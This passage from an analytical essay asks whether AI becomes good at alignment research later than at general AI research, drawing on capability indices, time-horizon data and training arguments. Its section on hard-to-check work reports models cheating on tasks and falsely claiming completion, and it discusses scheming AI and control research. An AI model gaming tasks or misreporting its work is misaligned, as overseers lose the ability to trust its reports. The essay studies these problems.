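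Adding one ordinary benchmark can change the result. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to his five benchmarks, only nine models had complete scores, and the first component explained 62% of the variance instead of 90%. HumanEval's weight on that component dropped from 0.45 to 0.20. Among models with scores on both HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, the two benchmarks correlated at only 0.04. The exact values mean little with so few models, but a benchmark's relation to the general factor clearly depends on which other benchmarks are included.

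Kearns also tested how well the other tasks predict a missing one. He left out each of his 19 tasks in turn, estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates and the lower 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. Ruan and colleagues' method, based on principal components, had an error of 1.47, which was not significantly worse than Kearns's. But the error of Kearns's method varied widely between tasks. It was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out when somebody could have done something.

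Those two tasks come from the same collection, have the same format and were run on the same models. Alignment research differs from the tested tasks far more than they differ from each other. Subtracting the effects of date and size makes the correlations among tested skills more trustworthy, but it can't show how an untested skill correlates with them.

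## How a skill can correlate with general capability and still arrive late

Premise 4 is that skills that depend on the same factor reach a useful standard at about the same time. A high correlation doesn't guarantee this, because it only shows that two sets of scores rise and fall together. Lowering every score in one set by 15 points doesn't change the correlation.

Suppose a company releases one model a year. Its models score 40, 55, 70 and 85% on general AI research tasks, and 25, 40, 55 and 70% on alignment research tasks. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. But if a model becomes useful at 70%, the company has a useful general AI researcher in the third year and a useful alignment researcher only in the fourth.

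The first step of PCA, standardising the scores, removes differences in their average level and in how fast they rise. In Krakauer's data, typical scores rose almost four times as fast on MATH as on MMLU, yet the two benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the first component.

### Turning a capability gap into months

To calculate a skill lag, choose a standard for each skill, find the general capability at which AI meets each standard, and divide the difference by the pace of progress:

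skill lag = (capability needed for alignment research − capability needed for general AI research) / pace.

A negative result means that AI becomes good enough at alignment research first.

Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 15 points a year on the ECI after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Using data from 1 September 2026, it estimated a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

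Progress may have sped up since then. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. The September trend pointed to about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record model. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI was changing how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scores 150 in the September data and 152 on a later page.

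The examples below use 15 points a year. Their thresholds, slopes and standard deviations are invented, except where a real benchmark is named.

### Difficulty, slope and residuals

The simplest cause of a lag is that one kind of work is harder for AI. AI might meet the standard for general AI research at a general capability score of 160 and the standard for alignment research at 170. If the score rises 15 points a year, the lag is 10/15 of a year, or 8 months. It would be the same even if both skills depended entirely on general capability.

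Tests in the same subject can differ greatly in difficulty. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 that scored 78% on a mock AIME, a competition exam for strong American school students, but only 19% on FrontierMath. A model would have to be considerably more capable to score 78% on FrontierMath.

Two skills can also have the same difficulty but different slopes. In the ECI formula, a model reaches a success rate p when its capability exceeds the difficulty by ln(p/(1 − p))/slope. To reach 80%, its capability must exceed the difficulty by 6.9 points if the slope is 0.2 and by 13.9 points if it is 0.1. The table assumes a difficulty of 160 for both kinds of research.

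| Success rate required | General AI research (slope 0.2) | Alignment research (slope 0.1) | Skill lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 153.1 | 146.1 | −5.5 months |
| 50% | 160.0 | 160.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 166.9 | 173.9 | 5.5 months |
| 95% | 174.7 | 189.4 | 12 months |

With these slopes, AI would occasionally produce good alignment research before it occasionally produced good general AI research, but it would become reliable at general AI research first. Early successes in alignment research could therefore be misleading. The higher rows matter most for work such as a safety case, where a single mistake can do serious harm.

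WeirdML and ARC-AGI show the same reversal because they have the same difficulty on the ECI scale but different slopes. If AI gains 15 ECI points a year, the fitted curves imply that it would reach 20% on WeirdML about nine months earlier than on ARC-AGI, but 80% about nine months later than on ARC-AGI.

A third cause is a negative residual, meaning models do worse at a skill than their general capability predicts. In the one-factor model, the unique part of a standardised score has a standard deviation of √(1 − loading²). To make up for a shortfall of one such standard deviation, general capability must rise by √(1 − loading²)/loading of its own standard deviations. If one standard deviation of general capability is 10 points, the delay is 10√(1 − loading²)/loading points.

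| Loading | Extra capability needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.8 points | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 10.2 points | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 22.9 points | 18 months |

A lower loading lengthens the delay because the skill can fall further below the level that general capability predicts, and each added point of general capability makes up less of that shortfall.

Shortfalls this large do occur. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports an ECI of 152 for that model and 151 for GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 48% for GPT-5 Pro. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro solved 20%. If that tier has a slope between 0.1 and 0.2, the difference in mathematics is equivalent to 8 to 16 ECI points, or six months to a year of progress.

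A shortfall in one company's models doesn't necessarily delay the whole field. The field reaches the standard as soon as any company's model does, and the first model to do so may well be unusually good at alignment research for its general capability. The field falls behind only if all the leading companies' models have the same weakness. But one company could have the best model for general AI research while a competitor has the best model for alignment research, and the two companies might not share their models.

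The three causes can add up or cancel out. Gaps of 10 points from difficulty, 6.9 from slope and 4.8 from a residual would total about 22 points, or 17 months. But if alignment research were 10 points easier than general AI research, that advantage would nearly cancel the other two gaps.

Very short lags would be hard to detect. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so the uncertainty is about two and a half months of progress in either direction. The record score also rises in jumps as companies release new models. It rose from 158.6 to 161.7 on one day in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. If one skill had required a score of 159 and another had required 161, AI would have reached both thresholds that day.

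### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the clearest real example of skills that improve together but reach the same level years apart. METR originally measured time horizons on software and research tasks. For this comparison, it estimated time horizons from published scores on nine other benchmarks, using human completion times, some measured and some estimated.

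The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and the horizons were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites or desktop programs, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR concluded that computer use was about two years behind.

The arithmetic is the same as for the ECI, with doublings in place of points. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, because 2 to the power of 5.6 is about 50. At four months per doubling, closing it takes about 23 months. At the slower 2019 to 2025 average of 196 days per doubling (METR, 2026), it would take about three years.

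One weak component, accurate mouse clicking, may explain part of the gap. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate clicks. The models often planned the right steps and then missed the button. METR notes that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, the other computer-use benchmark, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it.

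Self-driving was also improving more slowly. The distance Tesla's system could drive without a human taking over doubled about every 20 months. When growth rates differ like this, the lag gets longer as the standard rises. Suppose two skills both have a time horizon of one hour today, and one doubles every 4 months while the other doubles every 20. The first reaches 32 hours after 20 months and the second after 100, a lag of almost seven years. The logarithms of the two time horizons would still correlate perfectly over time, because both follow straight lines.

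METR describes the individual estimates as noisy. For several benchmarks it had only an overall score, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Tesla figures came from drivers' reports and tracking apps, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead. But errors in the size of a gap have a limited effect on the estimated lag. If computer-use horizons were 25 times shorter instead of 50, the lag would shrink by only one doubling time, or about four months.

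The comparison also covers too few domains with short time horizons to show whether lagging skills usually catch up. Computer use has improved since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1. People completed about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, but the two versions aren't directly comparable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

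### Four skills with human baselines

In August 2026, researchers extended the ECI from one capability to four and added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They used more than one capability because many tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa, so a single scale can't place people and models correctly on both kinds of task. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

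The researchers named the four skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The table leaves out "legacy QA", which is mainly older question-answering tests that nobody had run on the latest models.

| Skill | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics questions | above every human group | – |
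| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled generalists | above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | probably above average people, below experts | level with experts by spring 2027 |

By this estimate, models had passed the experts in scientific knowledge by 2023 but would not match them on abstract puzzles until 2027, roughly four years later, though both skills were judged by the same kind of human standard.

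The first date is weaker evidence about research skill than it appears, because the science tests reward broad recall. An AI system may know more facts than any chemist and still be bad at chemistry. On one of the chemistry tests, experts with a doctorate in the field scored only 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

The dates are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills until the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles but would soon pass every human group on agentic tasks. The forecasts predate the models released that autumn.

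The statistical model adds up an AI model's four skills, weighting each by its importance to a benchmark. A strong skill can therefore make up for a weak one, which matters for alignment research. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all four skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

Research may often be limited by the weakest of the skills it needs. A model that can write code and run experiments but can't tell a good argument from a bad one will not do conceptual research well. If AI can run experiments reliably at a general capability score of 160 but can't judge arguments reliably until 175, work that needs both becomes possible only at 175. If scores rise 15 points a year, that is a year later than work that needs only experiments. METR similarly argues that the date when AI research in general is automated will probably depend on the last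 skills to be automated.

### Whether capability has a unit

The calculations so far assume that an ECI point is a fixed amount of capability, but there are good reasons to doubt this. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. For example, if one person answers six of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

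The ECI turns scores into distances between models by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same basic form. Other curves fit about equally well. According to the essay, straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variance, versus 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

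The essay treats the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. It treats the way people design benchmarks as a bigger one. People create new tests to distinguish between the best current models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. Many test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. This shift could partly explain the apparent acceleration in 2024, although the essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive.

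Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but the essay argues that using it leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was a little more than one doubling.

The choice of capability scale doesn't change the length of a lag that has already happened, as long as the scale keeps the models in the same order. If AI meets one standard in March and the other in November, the lag is eight months whether researchers measure capability in ECI points, minutes or ranks.

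Forecasts are more vulnerable because they assume that progress will continue at a steady pace on some scale. Suppose the best time horizon has just risen from 5 to 10 hours in four months, and alignment research requires 20 hours. If time horizons keep doubling at that pace, AI will reach 20 hours in another four months. If they keep growing by 5 hours every four months, it will take eight. It is practical to choose a scale on which past progress has been regular, and the ECI record has followed a nearly straight line since September 2024. But if benchmark designers helped to produce that line, it is a weaker guide to the future. An 8-month forecast is therefore best read as "probably several months".

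Choosing comparable standards is also partly a matter of judgement. The skill lag compares AI with human experts in each field, but other yardsticks are possible. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a bat, which might judge human vision astonishing and human sonar atrocious. The human yardstick makes sense here because the question is when AI can take over work that people now do.

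Even when AI is compared with humans, the standard has to reflect actual work. METR cautions that a model with an 8-hour time horizon can do roughly what a new employee or outside contractor could do in that time, which is less than an experienced professional who knows the project could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A forecast that equates a high benchmark score with the ability to replace a researcher could get both dates wrong, possibly by different amounts.

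### When a few months matter

The same capability gap can produce very different lags, depending on how fast models improve. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models, a 10-point gap takes 20 months to close. At 14 points a year, it takes less than nine months, and if automated research raised the pace to 60 points a year, it would take two months.

The pace could well rise during the lag, since by then AI would have met the standard for general AI research. There are early signs of this. Globaia, a website that summarises AI data, describes an assessment that METR carried out inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, and reports that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. If the ECI also rose twice as fast, an 8-month lag would shrink to four months. But much alignment research is not well specified, so AI might speed it up by less.

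A shorter lag is not necessarily safer. With a 10-point gap, AI systems become 10 points more capable before they can do alignment research to the required standard, whether that takes 20 months or two. GPT-5.5 Pro, at 162 points, came a little over eight months after GPT-5, at 150. A faster pace leaves human researchers less time to study each new system.

A company can't close a gap in difficulty by pausing. If AI needs 170 points to do alignment research well, stopping at 160 gives human researchers more time but doesn't produce an AI system that can take over from them. The company would have to build the stronger system before pausing. A gap caused by a negative residual is easier to deal with, because the company may be able to train the missing skill without making its models more generally capable.

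Other delays last a fixed amount of time instead, for example if human experts need eight months to produce and check training examples. Faster progress makes these delays more dangerous. AI would gain 10 points in that time at today's pace, but 100 points at ten times that pace, which is five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

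## Why training might leave alignment research skill behind

Premise 3 is that skill at alignment research depends on the general factor as strongly as skill at general AI research does. None of the score matrices described so far has a column for alignment research, so we can't get its loading from them. But developers can train some skills much more easily than others. If conceptual research is one of the harder skills to train, models could keep rising on the general factor while their conceptual work improves slowly.

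### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts the same problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that pass a check. The check compares the model's final answer with the known one in mathematics, and runs a set of tests in programming. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the process on a huge scale.

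This method works well for parts of general AI research. For example, a model might rewrite a training script, and a program could measure whether the new script reaches the same prediction error in less time.

Suppose a model writes an argument that a certain kind of AI system would hide its goals during testing. No program can check whether the argument is right. The developer could ask experts to grade it, but experts are scarce and often disagree. Another AI could grade it instead, but that would push the model towards the grader's existing views.

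*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. On others, people make systematic errors. Physicists in the 19th century, for instance, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

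Suppose developers train a model on judgements like these. Before training, 60 of every 100 arguments it writes are sound, 30 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a subtle mistake that graders always miss. If training eliminates every kind of argument that graders reject, 60 of every 70 remaining arguments are sound, so accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. But the graders now approve everything the model writes, so more training on their grades can't make it more accurate.

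Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment research. A developer who wants a more capable model can measure its capability, change the training and measure again. An alignment researcher can't safely deploy a powerful model to find out whether it would do serious harm once people rely on it, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Even tasks that look crisp involve some of this judgement. An AI agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model must choose which behaviours to look for and decide what an ambiguous response means.

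All this could weaken premise 3 even if every skill improved a little. As developers spend more on RLVR, models will score higher on benchmarks that programs can grade and on the general factor estimated from them. Conceptual skill will keep up only if the training transfers to it. In the transfer experiments described earlier, models improved a lot in some untrained domains and hardly at all in others.

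### Philosophy as the extreme case

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, has warned for several years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. AI training needs either massive amounts of data or fast, easily obtained feedback, and these fields have neither. Researchers also have little understanding of what makes philosophical reasoning good, a subject known as metaphilosophy. Dai expects that, without a deliberate effort to fix this, AI will speed up mathematics, programming, science and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy.

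Dai's earlier post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy to hands, which image generators of the time often drew with four or six fingers. Hands take up a small part of most pictures, and other objects often hide some of the fingers, so the generators had few good examples to learn from. Good philosophical writing is also scarce and makes up a small share of the training data.

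But hands are a fairly easy problem, because developers can take more photographs, they understand the anatomy, and anyone can see when a hand is wrong. Philosophy is harder because good new examples are slow to produce, people don't agree on the principles, and progress is hard to recognise.

Dai also describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree often reach different conclusions, and it takes judgement to decide which branches are worth exploring. AI could extend the tree faster than anyone can read it, yet be no better at judging which conclusion is right. It might even slow philosophy down if it became better at persuading people of bad ideas than at finding good ones.

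On the other hand, he has noted that AI might accelerate philosophy and strategy more than science, because science more often has to wait for experimental results. This is about how fast the work would go once AI could do it well, so it doesn't answer the worry about skill.

Dai argues from the conditions for training and gives no measurements. The argument also applies to only part of alignment research. It is a strong reason to doubt that a model's mathematics scores will predict how well the model judges a safety case, but only a weak reason to doubt that they will predict how well it measures reward hacking.

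### Reports from hard-to-check work

Ryan Greenblatt described his experience using AI models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, often for large projects that they carried out unsupervised. On difficult tasks that programs couldn't easily check, he found that the models often skipped parts of the work, reported that they had finished and played down the faults. On some kinds of very hard task, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

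In one case, he had AI systems write a set of questions that each took several steps to answer. In the first version, the wording of the question gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but it immediately pointed out the fault when he asked whether there were any issues.

So the model had the skill to find the fault but didn't use it until Greenblatt asked. If a model willing to do the work would have reported the fault, this isn't strictly a lag in skill. Greenblatt suspects that training caused this by rewarding work that looked successful on tasks graders couldn't check properly. He says he is guessing about causes, and that in many of his examples he can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the inclination.

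He tried to solve the problem with checklists and separate AI reviewers. A combination designed for his tasks fixed roughly 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another. Reviewers sometimes believed misleading reports, even when he had told them to look for that type of cheating. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because projects that involved cheating achieved less but looked better.

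Premise 3 depends largely on whether alignment research suffers more from this than general AI research does. Greenblatt thought the overselling probably harmed safety work only modestly more at the time, but he expected the difference to grow. He saw a larger difference in a related problem. Models seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check.

He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and where checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Many conceptual problems in alignment research fit that description.

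These are one user's impressions. Greenblatt notes that he works on unusually hard tasks and that people who closely supervise a model on ordinary programming would see fewer problems. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Still, the pattern fits what we would expect if training rewarded looking successful wherever graders couldn't check whether the work was actually good.

Dai replied to the post by distinguishing an AI that doesn't try very hard from one that tries but isn't good enough. He suggested that lack of skill may be the more serious problem because it is harder to see. Users notice when a model leaves an easy task unfinished, which gives companies a reason to fix the lack of effort. Models might then work diligently on alignment and still produce flawed solutions that look good to people and to the models themselves.

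### A hypothesis that training erodes open-ended thinking

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* proposes the bolder hypothesis that RLVR makes models worse at conceptual work. If so, an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) might be better at philosophy than the finished model.

One suggested cause is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) narrows the range of ideas a model produces. The essay's clearest evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Models trained with RLVR solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base models solve more when each gets many attempts.

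Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After training, the chance is 70% on one problem and zero on the other. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 35% of the problems on average and the base model solves 10%. With 50 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can never solve more than one.

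Other researchers dispute this evidence. It comes from particular open models and benchmarks, and some groups report that longer and more careful reinforcement learning increases the number of problems a model can solve. Diversity measurements also mostly compare words and phrasing, so they can't easily distinguish a model with fewer ideas from one that expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. Part of any decline in diversity is good, because the model has stopped giving bad answers.

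The essay also suggests that RLVR discourages models from admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get no reward, a model that is 20% sure of an answer does better by guessing. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. This is consistent with the suggestion, but those questions have known answers. Measuring whether RLVR makes models treat open questions as settled would be more relevant to conceptual research, but the essay reports finding no such measurement.

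There are good reasons to doubt that an earlier checkpoint would be a better researcher overall. Conceptual work involves keeping a long argument consistent and checking each step, and RLVR seems to improve those skills. RLVR may also make some ideas less likely without removing them, in which case asking for many different answers could recover them. Models already lose diversity in earlier stages of training, so RLVR can't be the only cause of the loss.

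Researchers could test whether RLVR damages conceptual thinking by comparing checkpoints of the same model. The essay suggests using forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known, and having philosophers grade whether a model notices a false premise and weighs the alternatives. Until somebody does this, the claim remains speculative. But premise 3 could fail even without such damage, because a skill that improves more slowly than the rest would also lag.

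### Scores for ten research areas

One forecaster tried to estimate which areas of machine learning research AI will speed up first. The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for features that make automation easier.

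The factors and their weights are:

- how short the tasks are (1.0)
- how far the work depends on routine engineering as opposed to new insight (1.5)
- how much training data is available (0.2)
- how clear the feedback is (2.5)
- how far extra labour helps without extra computing power (2.5)
- how little harm a scheming AI could do to the research (0.4)
- how strong a commercial incentive companies have to automate it (0.5)

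The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. These scores are about a tenfold speedup in progress, while premise 3 is about skill. A highly skilled AI may be unable to speed up an area much if, for example, that area needs more computing power. The last column of the table therefore recalculates the scores from the four factors closest to skill (task length, insight, data and feedback), keeping their original weights.

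| Research area | All seven factors | Four factors closest to skill |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | |
| Interpretability (studying how models work inside) | 5.53 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.6 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 4.76 | 4.2 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do) | 5.78 | 5.1 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 5.5 |
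| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.3** |
| *Capabilities* | | |
| Better methods for initial training | 5.37 | 6.3 |
| Better methods for later training | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 | 6.9 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 | 7.4 |
| Making training and use cheaper | 7.09 | 7.6 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.0** |

The gap between the average scores for capabilities and safety research grows from 1.2 to 2.7, mainly because the recalculation leaves out computing power. Safety research scores much better on that factor, since more of it can advance through extra labour alone. With the four remaining factors, even the highest-scoring area of safety research falls below the lowest-scoring area of capabilities research.

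Alignment theory is by far the lowest, at 1.6, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. The other four safety areas average 4.9, still well below the capabilities areas.

Feedback accounts for about 72% of the four-factor gap. It has the largest weight, and its average score is 3.4 for safety and 7.5 for capabilities. Task length contributes almost nothing because the two groups have nearly equal averages. The result therefore depends mostly on the claim that capabilities research has clearer measures of success. The argument about RLVR relies on the same claim, so the result is not independent evidence for it.

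The scores are judgements that combine the forecaster's own ratings with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed a sample of papers from each area, and describes the result as highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. A difference of 2.7 points can't be converted into months of lag.

A commenter objected that capabilities research will face longer tasks and worse feedback as models improve. If a model can handle most week-long tasks, developers need harder ones to see whether a new training method has improved it, and each test may take a week or more to run. They can wait for the results or rely on a quicker test that may mislead them.

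Safety researchers already face that problem. The most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to give it enough power to do so and watch. Researchers can't run that test, so they use substitutes, many of which take only minutes or hours. The commenter therefore expected long tasks to hold back capabilities research more than alignment research.

The objection is weaker for efficiency research, where researchers can measure gains while keeping the model's capability the same, and for initial training, where they can use the model's error in predicting text. It applies more to later training, training data and agent software. If feedback in those three areas became as poor as it is in the average safety area, the four-factor gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.7. Longer tasks would reduce it further.

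Another commenter pointed out that quantity sometimes matters more than quality. Researchers in AI control can use thousands of examples of an AI inserting a security flaw into code, even if most would fool only amateurs. An AI with mediocre research skills could produce them. Capabilities researchers probably get less from many mediocre ideas about initial training. The forecaster agreed that this favours AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, although the forecaster's model does not include it.

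### How alignment research could keep pace

The argument from checkable rewards is much weaker for experimental alignment research, much of which Carlsmith counts as normal science. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper cautions that results on such failures may not extend to open-ended research that people struggle to supervise.

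General AI research also requires judgement that is hard to grade, such as deciding which line of research deserves a year of work or whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Premise 3 compares alignment research with general AI research, so weak judgement counts against the premise only if alignment research needs more of that judgement. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that evaluation problems can also slow the automation of capabilities research, which gives companies a reason to solve them. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may do less harm, so a solution that is good enough for those fields might not be good enough for alignment.

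How much this helps depends on which solution companies find, and Redwood Research's post outlines several possibilities. Companies could collect better training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to check, or make AI so good at improving simple measures that the harder judgements hardly matter. Neither would help conceptual alignment research much. Better supervision methods might help with the parts of safety research that experts mostly agree on. The best outcome would be a general training method that also improves performance on tasks nobody can grade. That would probably solve most of the problem, as long as the AI isn't scheming.

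Developers could also train for conceptual skill directly. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a "ladder" in which human philosophers grade the quality of an AI's arguments, whether or not they agree with its conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve it. The improved AI then grades the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

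Another plan, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuition and another to simplicity. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then rely on the best performer for philosophy.

Philosophical skill might arise without special training. Evolution did not select people for solving philosophical puzzles, but their general reasoning ability let them make some progress. Bentham's Bulldog thinks something similar could happen with AI, and rates the models available at the time as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. If that happens, conceptual research would load highly on the general factor.

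Bentham's Bulldog presents these as possibilities, putting the odds at perhaps 60% that the world could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, without saying when. Premise 3 needs a stronger claim, because an AI that became an excellent philosopher five years after becoming an excellent engineer would prove Bentham's Bulldog right but still have a long skill lag.

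Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the missing skill would be easy to train. On tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, a grader's approval doesn't show that an argument is correct, so training based on human grades may be flawed from the start. Training on a related task that is easier to check may not teach the skill either. Suppose developers want AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI may become very good at predicting their results but no better at designing the experiments.

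Developers could test a model's alignment research skill on projects that were finished after its training data ends. They would give the model the early notes and code and see whether it can continue the work as well as people did. Some judgements that were hard at the time would have known answers. This could help developers measure the skill and check whether a training method improves it, though it works only for problems that somebody has already solved.

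Premise 3 is plausible for experimental alignment research, where the work and the feedback resemble those in general AI research, but doubtful for conceptual alignment research. The mechanism by which training could leave conceptual skill behind is clear, and nobody has yet shown that a training method reliably avoids this, but nobody has measured how much weaker the resulting skill is.

### Undetected errors

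Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry that a company could automate alignment research, get convincing but wrong results, and deploy a dangerous system because of them. They assume for the sake of argument that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming. At each stage, these systems help produce an overall assessment of the risk that the next, more capable system is scheming. If the assessment is too optimistic, the company may learn this only after deployment, when it may be too late to correct the mistake.

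Current models already make errors of the relevant kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today. The worry is that, on harder work, training on human approval will remove only the errors that reviewers notice.

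AI may make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems can produce far more research than people can review carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too unfamiliar for people to follow. If AI systems also design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

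Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability that a new model is scheming and reads ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and provide no evidence about scheming, the probability is about 5%, 50 times higher. Papers from copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training and weaknesses.

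This argument is partly about skill, since an AI that can't combine related evidence properly lacks an ability that alignment research needs and that general AI research may need less often. The rest is about checking, since even if AI made no more mistakes than human experts, progress would suffer if its mistakes were harder to find. Mistakes that are hard to find also make the skill lag hard to measure, because a company might believe its AI has reached the standard for alignment research when it has only become better at convincing reviewers.

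### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* is more about progress than skill. Its argument about institutional capacity could be correct even if all four premises were true. A highly skilled AI system's work could still move slowly if, for example, nobody had decided who should check its results or what to do if they showed a danger.

Conversely, a company with excellent procedures for using AI in alignment research would gain little from them while its models were poor at the conceptual part. Better training could shorten a skill lag, but people and organisations have to build institutional capacity, and they can start before the models are ready.

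## Direct measurements of skills used in alignment research

To test premise 3 directly, researchers would score many models on both alignment research and general AI research, then compare how strongly each set of scores correlates with a measure of general capability, such as the ECI.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a long lag, so they would also have to compare the models with human experts in each field and check whether the newest models do worse at alignment research than their general capability predicts. Each of the studies below does only part of this.

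### Safety benchmarks and general capability

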